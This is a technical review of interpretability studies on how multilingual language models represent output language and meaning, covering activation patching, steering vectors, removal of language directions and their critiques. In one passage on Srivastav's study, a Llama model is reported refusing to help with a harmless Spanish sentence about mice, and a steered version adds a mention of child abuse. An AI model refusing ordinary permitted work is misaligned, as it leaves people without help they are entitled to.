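The difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the part of the state that the dictionary misses, and no feature edit can change it. For Gemma, the dictionary's accuracy ranges from 0.90 to 0.96 across the layers examined, so the missing part is 4 to 10% as long as the state. The shift that turns an output into English may also be short compared with the state, so a dictionary could reproduce most of the state and still miss much of this shift.

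For Qwen, the accuracy is only 0.45 to 0.73. Feature edits failed there too, but this is weak evidence because up to half of the state is missing. For Llama, the accuracy is 0.26 to 0.55, and the researchers found no language-specific features and did not run the test. Another dictionary or another way of selecting features might have succeeded, and editing features does change the output language in other experiments. The Gemma test shows only that the selected features are not enough to cause the switch at this position.

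The dictionary was accurate enough to detect content in Gemma. For each pair, the researchers called a feature shared if it was active in at least 90% of the donor prompts and sentence-specific otherwise. They then subtracted the sentence-specific part from the matched state before copying it. Compared with copying the intact state, this raised the chrF++ score of the English output by 4.60 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and 18.48 points at layer 28.

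Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more harm at every layer tested, so the result depends on which features are removed. The result supports the order found by patching. Up to layer 16, the sentence-specific part of the state only interferes with the switch to English, and from layer 17 the model uses it.

The same test also ruled out one explanation for an odd result in the late layers. At layer 32, the mean donor raised chrF++ by 36.3 points, compared with 31.5 for the matched donor, although the mean contains no particular sentence. If the matched donor's content were interfering with the receiving prompt's, removing it should have helped, but it made the result worse. The two donors had about equal xCOMET-XL scores, so Qian and Scherrer conclude that the matched donor leads to different wording, not worse translations.

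### Why could Italian move so early?

In the word-translation swap, Italian could replace Chinese from layer 12 of 32, whereas in Gemma, specific non-English languages transfer from about layer 24 of 34. The gap is smaller between comparable languages. Italian is a high-resource language in Latin script, and its closest counterpart among Qian and Scherrer's pairs is German in a prompt for Chinese. If German belongs to the early group, as their description implies, it transferred at a relative depth of 0.44 to 0.50, not far from Italian at about 0.4.

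It is still unclear why Chinese, Hindi and Swedish transfer so late. The earlier swaps give little basis for comparison, because the word-translation swap always used donors with Italian as the target language and the multilingual fact swaps always used English donors.

The experiments in *Separating Syntax from Language* used more donor languages and scored a single token. In Llama 3 8B, patching from a Dutch prompt into a French one changed the output language starting at layer 17 and the concept starting at layer 19. With donor prompts for Japanese or Turkish output, the probability of the receiving prompt's content in the donor's language peaked when layer 16 was patched, but rose by only 0.04. With Turkish donors alone, on another type of sentence, the peak was 0.12 at layer 17. Patching middle layers can therefore transfer languages other than the large Western European ones, but only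 weakly.

Differences between models cannot be the main explanation, because the student replication moved Italian into prompts for Russian in Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which Qian and Scherrer found that related languages transfer only from layer 24. Such differences may still contribute. Dumas and colleagues found a smaller language-only stage in Llama 3 8B than in Llama 2 7B, so this stage may be smaller in the newer models.

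#### One token or a whole sentence

Scoring whole sentences probably explains some of the low flip rates. After a patch at layer 32, Gemma has only one layer left, so the patch can influence little beyond the first token. English donors still had a large effect at that layer, so one English token at the start must be enough to keep most translations in English.

A Swedish first token is less decisive. Nynorsk and Swedish share many words, so the token may fit both languages, and the five Nynorsk examples are still in the prompt. The model can therefore continue in Nynorsk. *Translation Heads* found that the first token usually reveals the language, except in cases such as names and punctuation, but this is harder when the languages are so close. The failure to flip related languages may therefore be due less to the copied state than to the tokens that come after it.

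Patches can affect more than one token. Körner and colleagues had EuroLLM generate five tokens and could still transfer a concept by patching layers up to about 14. To control the output language, *Translation Heads* added vectors at every new token and produced whole sentences, but the prompts did not name a competing language.

Scoring the complete output does not explain why Chinese and Hindi begin to transfer so late. If a patch at layer 16 made the first token Chinese in a prompt for Khmer, the rest of the sentence should turn Chinese at least as often as after a patch at layer 24, because the earlier patch also alters more of the states that later tokens can attend to. But flips into these languages mostly begin at layers 22 to 24, so the layer-16 patch probably does not make even the first token Chinese. Qian and Scherrer's measurements of the complete output do not test this directly.

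#### Competition from the receiving prompt

The type of prompt may matter more. *Separating Syntax from Language* compares short constructed phrases, such as "I saw the green car", with 27 natural sentences from FLORES-200, and scores a single token in both cases. The table shows the largest increase in probability from a patch at any layer.

| Model | Donor's language, receiving prompt's content: constructed / natural | Donor's language and content: constructed / natural |
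| --- | --- | --- |
| mGPT | 0.12 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.41 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.52 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.56 |

On natural sentences, patching hardly transfers the language alone, although it transfers the donor's complete answer at least as well as before. The number of scored tokens can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both sets. The two sets use different languages, and the researchers consider 27 sentences too few for firm conclusions, but the comparison suggests that a language-only stage is easier to find with short, uniform phrases.

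One possible reason is that natural sentences contain more text in the receiving prompt's output language, and later layers can recover the language from that text after a patch. Such competition between the donor and receiving languages would also explain the Kashmiri exception, where the receiving language is so weak that Russian and Ukrainian transfer at layer 17. If so, the onset layer depends on both languages, as in the word-translation swap, and the output language is not set at a fixed layer.

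*Translation Heads* found that, in English-to-French prompts, the two most important attention heads for the output language in Gemma 3 4B are in layers 17 and 24. Both heads can still bring information about the receiving language to the last position after a patch at layer 16, but neither can after a patch at layer 24. This could explain why most languages transfer only when patched at later layers, but not why English transfers at layer 16. Disabling the layer 24 head during an earlier patch would show whether it prevents Chinese or Hindi from transferring.

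## Steering Spanish and Chinese text with English vectors

When Qian and Scherrer copied a whole hidden state from a prompt for English output, the answer usually switched to English. This makes it hard to tell whether a concept taken from English text can influence a text that stays in another language. Researchers can get around the problem with a steering vector made from two contrasting words. If the state for a word is a concept part plus a language part, subtracting the state for "Bad" from the state for "Good" gives

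$$\delta = \left(z_{\text{GOOD}} + z_{\text{English}}\right) - \left(z_{\text{BAD}} + z_{\text{English}}\right) = z_{\text{GOOD}} - z_{\text{BAD}}$$

The language part cancels because both words are English, so adding $\delta$ should change the content of a Spanish text without turning it into English. If the concept parts are the same in every language, "Bueno" and "Malo" should give the same vector as the English pair and work equally well. If the model's concepts are tied to English, the English pair should work better, even in Spanish text. Two groups have made this comparison and disagree about what it shows.

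### "Good" and "Bad" in three languages

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in its middle layers, whatever their language. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a hub in the brain combines information from the different senses. To find out whether models use this shared region or merely have one, they changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese texts in the smallest versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. For the English vector, they

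1. ran the model on "Good" and on "Bad" and saved the hidden states at layer 17 of 32;
2. subtracted one state from the other and multiplied the difference by 5;
3. added the result at layer 17, at the beginning of the text, while the model continued a Spanish or Chinese prefix.

To make the text more negative, the researchers reversed the direction. They made the Spanish vector from "Bueno" and "Malo" and the Chinese vector from 好 and 坏. The 1,000 Spanish prefixes came from the InterTASS dataset, and the 1,000 Chinese prefixes came from Amazon reviews. Because the Llama models tended to switch to English, the researchers also added an instruction in Spanish or Chinese stating that all the following text is in that language.

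Three other models scored the continuations. A multilingual classifier rated sentiment, and Llama 3.1 70B measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable and indicates more fluent text. A third model measured relevance by comparing the meaning of each continuation with that of its prefix. The table shows average sentiment over ten runs with different random seeds, where a higher score is more positive.

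| Model and text | No vector | English vector: negative / positive | Vector from the text's language: negative / positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.097 / 0.149 | 0.143 / 0.164 |
| Llama 2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.156 / 0.227 | 0.117 / 0.359 |
| Llama 3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.139 / 0.159 | 0.125 / 0.175 |
| Llama 3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.161 / 0.179 | 0.152 / 0.153 |

The English vector moved the average in the intended direction all eight times. If the vector had no effect, each row's three averages would fall in the order negative, none, positive about one time in six, and all four rows would do so only about once in 1,300. So an English vector can shift the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text.

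But six of the eight shifts are smaller than the standard deviation of the unsteered score across the ten runs. The other two are negative, and both are in Llama 2.

Wu and colleagues conclude that English vectors are about as effective as vectors from the text's own language. Measured by the distance between the negative and positive scores, the English vector has the larger effect for Spanish in Llama 2 and Chinese in Llama 3, and the same-language vector has the larger effect in the other two cases. The two vectors differ most for Chinese in Llama 2, but the positive Chinese vector raised the average perplexity there from 15 to 546, so some of the text must have become incoherent. The English vectors never raised perplexity by more than 1.4 or lowered relevance by more than 0.005. Neither kind of vector has a consistent advantage, although with effects this small, a modest advantage could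 easily go undetected.

Wu and colleagues used hidden states because the vectors in the unembedding matrix may already be aligned across languages. If "Good" minus "Bad" resembles "Bueno" minus "Malo" in that matrix, adding the English difference could steer Spanish text even if the middle layers had no shared region. Taking the states from layer 17 reduces this problem but may not remove it, because those states still include the words' input vectors, which may also be aligned across languages.

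The researchers also steered arithmetic with English number words. Given "4=1+", the model would normally write "3". To make it write "2" instead, they computed a vector for the difference between number words in English phrases such as "Eight equals to five plus" and added it at the plus sign. The model then often continued with "+1", which makes the equation correct. At the best steering strength, this happened in more than 90% of 846 sums.

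The model could have added the extra "+1" even without the vector, because "4=1+2" was already in its context. Wu and colleagues interpret the "+1" as evidence that the vector changed the model's reasoning and not just its next word, but it is safer to conclude that the state for an English number word can change which digit the model writes.

### Steering towards a topic

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, steered larger models towards particular words and found that English vectors worked best. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Aya 23 35B and Mixtral 8x22B in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

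The dataset contains 72 target words, with ten sentences and ten unfinished prompts for each word in each language. GPT-4o wrote the texts, and native speakers reviewed and corrected them. The prompts allow several continuations. For example, "She took a" could continue with the target word "bus" or with "walk".

For each prompt, the researchers added two vectors:

- The *topic vector* makes the target word more likely. It is the difference between the states for sentences containing the word and those for contrasting sentences, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate. For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", the researchers used a general set of contrasting sentences.
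- The *language vector* promotes the output language. For Dutch, it is the difference between states for Dutch and English sentences.

The researchers set the strengths to 5 for the topic and 10 for the language, based on five held-out words. An attempt succeeded if the model's sentence contained the target word and did not become incoherent or repetitive. This tests content more specifically than a sentiment score does, but it is narrow, because a sentence about a lion would not count as a success for "animal" unless it contained that word.

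English topic vectors were generally the most successful, even compared with vectors from the output language. When the model was writing Dutch, for example, a vector from English sentences tended to work better than one from Dutch sentences. Schut and colleagues plot the success rates as bars and do not state the size of the advantage. The results come from the best layers for each vector. On average, steering worked in 20 to 40% of the layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

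Topic vectors for the same word had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages. Adding the corresponding language vector raised the similarity, so part of the difference between the topic vectors must come from the language of the sentences.

Suppose that each topic vector is the sum of a part common to all languages and a part unique to that vector, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. A figure of 0.8 then means that the common part accounts for 80% of the vector's squared length. Most of what an English vector contributes would also be present in a Dutch one, and the advantage of English would have to come from the other 20%.

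### Which words pass through English

Schut and colleagues also used the logit lens to find out which words the models first represent in English. They had each model write 720 sentences and checked whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in the hidden states. GPT-4o judged the matches, accepting close synonyms, and the researchers verified 100 of its judgements by hand.

For Mandarin text, the logit lens showed an English equivalent for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. These differences roughly follow the models' training languages. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, whereas Schut and colleagues list English as the only training language for Gemma 2. The shares include words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch. For these words, the logit lens cannot show whether the model is passing through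 English or already producing Dutch.

Whether the lens shows an English equivalent first also depends on the type of word. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English equivalents for "du" and "le". Across the dataset, nouns and verbs often had an English stage, while prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. If these models use English as an intermediate step, they therefore seem to do so mainly for words that carry the content, rather than composing a complete English sentence and translating it.

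### Is the shared space neutral or centred on English?

Both groups accept that translations share much of their representation, but they disagree about the role of English. On the neutral account, the middle layers represent the concept LAKE, which merely lies close to the English word. On the English-centred account, which Schut and colleagues favour, the model first selects "lake" and then converts it into French.

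The difference could affect what models write. Chinese has separate words for an older brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟). A model that represents these concepts directly can keep them apart throughout, but one that first selects "brother" has to recover the brother's relative age from context. Both papers also warn that relying on English may carry cultural biases from English training data into other languages.

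#### Evidence for a neutral space

The averaging experiments are strong evidence for the neutral account, because EuroLLM could produce the right word from an average of states that contained no English. Wu and colleagues compared models with different training data, using 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences to measure the similarity of hidden states in Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2 and BLOOM. Chinese is the dominant language in Baichuan 2, while BLOOM's training data is relatively balanced. In all four models, translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

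When Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to BLOOM's middle layers, no language clearly dominated, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Translations still had similar representations in those layers, so a model can have a shared space without a readable intermediate language. The Llama models may work differently because they were trained mostly on English. The similarity measurements also don't show that BLOOM uses the shared space, and Wu and colleagues steered sentiment only in the Llama models.

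#### Evidence for an English-centred space

Schut and colleagues' main evidence is the steering advantage of English vectors, because it comes from changing the output and not only from reading hidden states. They argue that if the space were language-neutral, vectors from all languages should work equally well.

The logit-lens results from Baichuan 2 suggest a broader version of their account, in which models work in whichever language dominates their training. When Baichuan 2 processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words, and English words became closest only in the last layers. The lens is therefore not biased towards English in every model. But the neutral account predicts the same result, because training mostly on Chinese could place the shared concepts closest to Chinese words. Either account could also explain why English equivalents made up a larger share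 in Gemma 2 than in Aya 23.

Schut and colleagues also mixed the hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as "capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, in varying proportions. A mixture should keep the shared content and blend only the languages, so the model should still answer "Ottawa". In most cases, accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two original languages. All the models were most likely to answer in English, which they count as evidence that the space is English-centred. However, this preference concerns the output language, and a model could have it while representing the city in a language-neutral form. The accuracy of the mixtures supports shared content, which follows from both the English-centred and the language-neutral accounts.

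#### Could both be right?

Schut and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile their results with those of Dumas and colleagues, one of which is that a model may encode a language-neutral concept without using it to generate text. This explanation does not fit the averaging experiments well, because the later layers turned the averaged states into words.

Their other suggestion, that the task makes the difference, is harder to rule out. A translation prompt fixes the concept, so the model only has to find the word for it. In open-ended writing, the model also has to choose the concept, and it might rely more on English for that choice. No one has yet shown this by running both tasks on the same words in the same model.

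### Do English sentences just give better vectors?

The argument from steering assumes that the vectors from different languages are equally good estimates of the topic. If they are not, English could win in a neutral space too. Suppose that the topic vector from language $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = s + b_\ell + e_\ell$$

where $s$ is the direction for the topic that all languages share, $b_\ell$ is specific to the language, and $e_\ell$ is an error from having few or flawed example sentences. If the later layers respond only to $s$, the best vector is the one with the least of anything else in it. English vectors would then win if their error were small, even if the model never selected an English word.

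The error should be smaller in English for several reasons, including how the models divide words into tokens. The table shows the average number of tokens per target word.

| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Dutch | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.39 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 2.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.31 | 3.52 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.25 |
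| Aya 23 35B | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.83 | 1.88 |

English uses the fewest tokens per word in every model. When a word has several tokens, the model has to build its meaning across positions, so the hidden states at some positions may represent only part of the word.

The choice of words may also favour English. The dataset labels each topic with an English word, which does not always match a single concept in other languages. For "land", the French forms include "terrain" (plot of land), "campagne" (countryside) and "atterrir" (to land, as a plane does). For "brother", the Mandarin forms include both 哥哥 (older brother) and 弟弟 (younger brother). One of the Dutch sentences for "animal" is about a "huisdier" (pet). A vector built from such sentences mixes several concepts. English probably has less of this problem, although its forms for "food" include "cuisine" and "dish".

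Finally, these models were trained on more English than any other language, so they may represent the meaning of English sentences more accurately. English would then have a special role in how well the models understand their input, which is a weaker claim than that they choose their words in English. More accurate English vectors could also explain why steering with them worked across a wider range of layers.

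This explanation would also help explain why the two papers' results differ. Wu and colleagues made their vectors from pairs of common words, which leaves less room for flawed examples, and they found no consistent advantage for English. But their models were much smaller and the effects were weak, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How to separate the two explanations

Researchers could test this by matching the quality of the vectors. They would split the sentences for one topic and language in half, build a vector from each half and measure how similar the two vectors are. Low similarity would indicate a large error. They could then use fewer English sentences until the English vectors were no more consistent than the Dutch ones, and compare how well both steer. If English lost its advantage, that advantage probably came from better examples. Matching would not correct for mistranslated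 concepts, which could affect both halves equally, so the test would also need words with close equivalents in all the languages.

Another test would be to steer with the average of topic vectors from several languages, excluding English and the output language. For Dutch output, this leaves French, German and Mandarin. Under the simple model with a similarity of 0.8, a single vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the shared direction, compared with 0.96 for the average of three. If the English vector still steered better than this average, something specific to English would probably be helping. Researchers could check this by removing the English vector's component along the average and steering with only the remainder. If the English-centred account is right, this remainder should still make the Dutch target word more likely.

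Repeating the original experiment in Baichuan 2 would not settle the question, because Chinese vectors should work best if the model selects Chinese words, but also if it represents Chinese sentences more accurately. Deleting the direction for the English word "lake" from the middle layers while a model writes French would also be hard to interpret. If "lac" disappeared, the model might depend on the English word, or the concept LAKE might lie so close to that word that the deletion damaged both.

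The closest published comparison is the 2026 averaging experiment by Körner and colleagues, although they patched states in translation prompts and did not steer open-ended text. Concepts transferred in EuroLLM without an English donor. But averaging over many language pairs would also have reduced the error, so an English state of the same quality might still have an advantage. The English donor's lead in OLMo-2 could mean that this model relies on English words, or that it processes other languages less well.

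## Adding or removing the language signal

A steering vector for content is meant to leave the output language unchanged. The opposite experiment adds a vector for a language and checks whether the content stays the same. Researchers can also remove the language part of a hidden state. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) did both in two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B (24 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers).

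### How to find a language axis

Srivastav looked for one direction at each layer that separates two languages, the language axis. The calibration text was 20,000 translated sentence pairs from United Nations documents for each pair of languages. Srivastav

1. collected the hidden states for both languages and subtracted their common mean $\mu$;
2. applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most, and kept the first 150;
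3. measured how far apart the two languages lie along each direction, and kept the direction with the largest gap.

The last step uses Cohen's $d$, the distance between the two languages' averages divided by the typical spread within a language. Both sets of sentences have the same content, so a direction that separates them should reflect language rather than topic. But the axis is only one of 150 candidates, and the languages may also differ along others.

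If $d$ now stands for the axis itself, with length 1 and pointing towards the new language, and $\Delta$ for the average distance between the languages along it, steering changes a hidden state $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

With a strength $\alpha$ of 1, the state moves by exactly the average distance between the two languages. To remove the axis, Srivastav used

$$h' = h - \left((h-\mu)^{\top} d\right) d$$

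This sets the state's position along the axis to the common mean and leaves all other directions unchanged.

As a control, Srivastav added random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors, to test whether any large disturbance could change the output language.

The test prompts used 500 FLORES-200 sentences for English and Chinese and 100 for English and Spanish. In the published examples, the model comments on the sentence instead of translating it. Srivastav varied the layer, the strength and the prompt template and generated 1.26 million replies. The score for Chinese is the share of characters in Chinese script, and the score for Spanish is the probability that a language classifier assigns to Spanish.

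### Where steering works

At layer 18 of Qwen, steering English prompts towards Chinese with a strength of 5 gave a Chinese share of 0.994, compared with 0.027 for random vectors of the same length. In the other direction, the axis reduced the Chinese share from 0.890 to 0.001, while random vectors reduced it only to 0.866, so the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its length.

Random vectors are a weak control, however. Each model's hidden states have 2,048 entries, so a random vector typically has only about 2% of its length along any given axis. Many directions that the model uses for other purposes might also have a larger effect than a random one. A stricter control would steer along another principal component with a similar amount of variation.

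The best layers for steering depend on the languages and the model. In Qwen, steering from English to Chinese works poorly in the early layers, especially poorly at layer 12, and best at layers 17 to 23. Those last layers span relative depths of 0.71 to 0.96, starting at the depth where patching began to transfer specific non-English languages in Gemma. Steering from English to Spanish works at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and steering from Spanish to English works best at layers 12 to 17. In Llama, steering to Chinese works at layers 4 to 6 and 11 to 16, and steering to Spanish works at layers 4 to 10 and 14 to 16.

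Srivastav suggests that Qwen changes from language-independent concepts to language-specific syntax at layer 12, and that an intervention there disrupts both. But Llama has no such barrier, and the intervention works for Spanish in Qwen at much earlier layers. Srivastav fitted a separate axis at each layer, so the layer 12 axis could also work poorly for Chinese.

Another reason for caution is that clean results in Qwen mostly needed a strength of 2 or 3, which moved the state two or three times the normal distance between the languages. The model's own Chinese states don't usually lie that far along the axis. Perhaps the axis captures only part of the difference between the languages, and a larger push makes up for the rest. The experiment shows that pushing along one direction is enough to change the language, but not that the model normally chooses its language by a state's position along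 that direction.

### Does the content survive?

Srivastav writes that steering within the best layers produces "semantically preserved translations". This claim rests on sample replies, some of which contradict it. The reported scores measure the output language, repetition, the variety of tokens and the size of the intervention, but not whether meaning is preserved. Srivastav leaves standard measures of translation quality to future work.

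In one Chinese prompt, the Swedish Academy has given up trying to reach Bob Dylan about his 2016 Nobel Prize. Without steering, Qwen's reply disputes part of the story but correctly identifies Dylan as the winner. With steering towards English at layer 18, the reply is that he was never awarded the prize. In another example, the unsteered reply is about a diabetes researcher's identity, while the reply steered towards Spanish contains a hope that the information is useful and a question about the topic of the query. Other samples stay closer to the original reply.

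Srivastav also argues that steering changes the language without affecting refusals, but the samples show that a refusal can either survive the change or disappear. In the example, Llama refuses to help with a harmless Spanish sentence about mice that no longer have diabetes. Steering at layer 5 produces an English refusal that now mentions child abuse. Steering at layer 9 with a strength of 2 produces an English reply that asks for more context instead of refusing.

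A fair test would compare each steered reply with the model's unsteered replies to the same sentence in both languages, because the model may answer differently in English and Chinese even without the vector.

### Removing the axis

When Srivastav removed the axis from Chinese prompts in Qwen's early and middle layers, the Chinese share stayed at 0.890. Removing it at the last layer, layer 24, reduced the share to 0.176, and English replaced Chinese. In Llama, removal at the last layer reduced the share from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav concludes that English is the models' default and that they need an active signal to write in any other language. This would fit the English default that Qian and Scherrer proposed based on patching experiments.

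The result is weaker than it looks, because removal also pushes the state towards English. The calibration set contains equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so $\mu$ should lie about halfway between the two languages. A typical Chinese state therefore moves half the distance to English, and the average change is

$$h' - h \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\,d$$

where $d$ points towards English. This is the same as steering towards English with a strength of 0.5. At layer 24, a push of that size is powerful. When Srivastav steered English prompts towards Chinese there with a strength of 0.5, the Chinese share rose to 0.981.

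By the same reasoning, removing the axis from an English prompt should push it halfway towards Chinese. If the model still answered in English, that would be good evidence for an English default, whereas a switch to Chinese would mean that removal is only a form of steering. Srivastav writes that the model falls back to English regardless of the prompt, but reports removal figures only for Chinese prompts.

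The removal experiment also lacks a random control, which matters most at the last layer. Srivastav describes that layer as fragile in both models because steering there often causes repetitive text. Random vectors also partly changed the output language in Llama's late layers. The damage depends on the steering strength, since the reply at layer 24 with a strength of 0.5 had little repetition. Still, some of the drop in Chinese could come from disturbing a sensitive layer, and a lower share of Chinese characters can mean broken text instead of English.

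Even with a control, the last layer would reveal little about how the model determines its output language. The state there has to favour Chinese tokens whenever the model writes Chinese, but much earlier layers could have determined the language.

The study gives good evidence that a single direction can change the output language of these two models, but only weak evidence that the content stays intact or that removing the signal leaves English. It is a preprint by a single author. The models have 1 and 2 billion parameters, so the layer numbers may not hold for larger ones.

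### Better evidence for a return to English

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, found a similar return to English in Qwen 2.5 7B. They averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token for each of eleven languages and split these averages into a part that all the languages share and a small set of directions along which the languages differ. The more strongly they removed these directions, the more often the model answered non-English questions in English.

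Their plot of the hidden states also suggests that a state without a language signal resembles an English one rather than a halfway point between languages. After removal, the states for other languages moved towards the English ones, and the English states hardly moved. If removal placed every language at a common midpoint, English should have moved as well. Even Chinese moved towards English, although it is one of Qwen's main training languages. However, the plot shows only two dimensions of one middle layer.

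Removing the directions in the lower and middle layers barely changed the language of the replies, but removing them in the upper layers sharply reduced the share of replies in the language of the question. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they removed two sparse autoencoder features specific to one language and measured how well the model predicted text in several languages. Predictions worsened almost only for the language whose features they had removed, and mostly when they removed features in later layers. The other languages are a useful control, because general damage to the model would have affected them too.

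English was the exception, because removal had almost no effect at most layers. We would expect this if the models default to English, since there would be no English signal to remove. Another explanation, from Wong and colleagues, is that English may be spread over many features that also represent general concepts, in which case their method would have found too few of them to make a difference.

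### What removal leaves behind

If removing a language signal in the middle layers has no effect, the removal may have been incomplete. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how completely two methods remove the signal in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first was the method of Zhao and colleagues. The second subtracts the average over all translations of the same problem before looking for directions. After removing the directions, they trained a classifier to recognise the language from what was left.

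The classifier identified the correct language out of eleven in more than 99.7% of cases, even after 100 directions were removed. Removing one axis, as Srivastav did, therefore almost certainly leaves plenty of language information in the state, so an unchanged output is poor evidence that the model does not need that information at that layer.

A second classifier, trained on intact states and not retrained, did much worse. Removing ten directions with Zhao and colleagues' method lowered its accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three models, but only to 95% in the fourth. Removing random directions had no effect, but removing the ten directions with the most variation, which the researchers found without language labels, lowered accuracy to between 19% and 36% in the same three models. A direction whose removal lowers accuracy more than removing a random one is therefore not necessarily specific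 to language.

Zhao and colleagues reported that weakening the language signal in the middle layers and strengthening it again in the upper layers improves reasoning. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this intervention in Qwen 2.5 7B on school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of replies that met each criterion without an intervention, in the version with the most correct answers, and in the version with the most answers that were both correct and in the right language.

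| Intervention | Correct | In the language of the question | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.8 | 99.8 | 62.6 |
| Ten directions, half the usual dose | 65.8 | 80.6 | 53.8 |
| One direction, usual dose | 64.5 | 99.3 | 64.2 |

The version that produced the most correct answers also made the model answer in a different language from the question about one time in five. Punglia and colleagues found a similar trade-off without changing the hidden states. When they replaced the solved examples in the prompt with English ones and kept the question in its own language, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the share of replies in the right language fell by 64.7 points. Some of the apparent benefit of removing language may therefore come from letting the model work in English. The single-direction version avoids this problem, but its gain is small, and the researchers chose that version using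 the same questions on which they report the gain.

### Which languages overlap

Changing one language's signal could also affect other languages if their directions overlap. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, measured this overlap for English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they took words with single-token translations, subtracted each word's unembedding vector from its translation's, and averaged the differences to get a direction from one language to the other.

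The usual way to compare two directions is by the angle between them, but this can mislead. If all the words in the vocabulary vary a lot along one direction, two unrelated language directions may both lean that way and appear similar. Marinov and colleagues therefore used a causal inner product,

$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,b$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, a record of how much the vocabulary varies in each direction and how these variations go together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which all words vary. The idea is that two properties that can change independently should then have a product near zero. The name "causal" refers to this assumption and not to an intervention.

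Most pairs of directions with no language in common had products near zero. For example, the direction from English to French should be nearly independent of the one from Dutch to Swedish. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. The Dutch-Swedish direction was harder to estimate than the English-French one, and Spanish and Portuguese separated less clearly than more distant languages. The direction from Italian to Portuguese also partly separated French text from Spanish text, though it was built from neither. German directions overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns.

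The 28 pairs of eight languages give at most seven independent differences if the word lists match, because going from English to German and then from German to French amounts to going from English to French. Directions that share a language must also overlap. Even if the eight languages were unrelated and equally far from a common centre, the directions from English to German and from English to French would have a similarity of 0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most unrelated directions are nearly at right angles anyway. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that the informative part is which pairs deviate.

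They also found that the four languages in each family form the corners of a shape like a tetrahedron, with more similar languages nearer to each other. Almost any four points form a tetrahedron, so the shape alone means little, but it lies roughly at right angles to the direction for the family, which suggests that the models represent "Germanic" separately from the choice between German and Dutch.

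Adding a language direction to a state raised the probabilities of words in that language but gave the researchers only limited control over the generated text. The study therefore shows which languages overlap in the vectors used to score words, but not that steering one language disturbs a related one in practice. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet and belong to two European families, so the results may differ for more distant languages.

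### Moving English examples towards another language

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, added language vectors to the prompt and measured whether the model could still use the prompt's content. Each prompt contains six solved examples in English followed by a question in another language. Models often do better when the examples are in the language of the question, but such examples may not be available, so they kept the English examples and moved the examples' hidden states towards the question's language.

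The vector for Swahili, for instance, is the average Swahili state minus the average English one. Kirtane and Huang computed both averages at one layer, over all tokens of the same question-and-answer sequences in the two languages, then added the vector at that layer while the model read the prompt. For each language, they used separate validation questions to choose the layer, the vector's strength and which tokens to change. Changing only the tokens of the examples in the prompt worked best on average.

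The experiments covered 19 languages across three tasks: school mathematics problems (MGSM), simpler arithmetic problems (MSVAMP), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI). The table shows average accuracy in percent with English examples, steered English examples, and examples in the language of the question.

| Model | MGSM: English / steered / same language | XNLI: English / steered / same language | MSVAMP: English / steered / same language |
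| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 / 65.9 / 68.2 | 61.4 / 64.3 / 65.0 | 65.8 / 68.6 / 70.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0 / 71.8 / 73.2 | 74.8 / 75.5 / 74.5 | 75.2 / 76.7 / 77.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.6 / 84.2 / 84.7 | 72.7 / 74.7 / 76.5 | 82.1 / 83.9 / 83.0 |

Steering raised the average in all nine cases, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Kirtane and Huang repeated the Llama experiment on MGSM with three random seeds and found an average gain of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8). When the model translated the examples first, its accuracy was about the same as with steering (66.1% compared with 65.9%), but it generated about 324 extra tokens per question.

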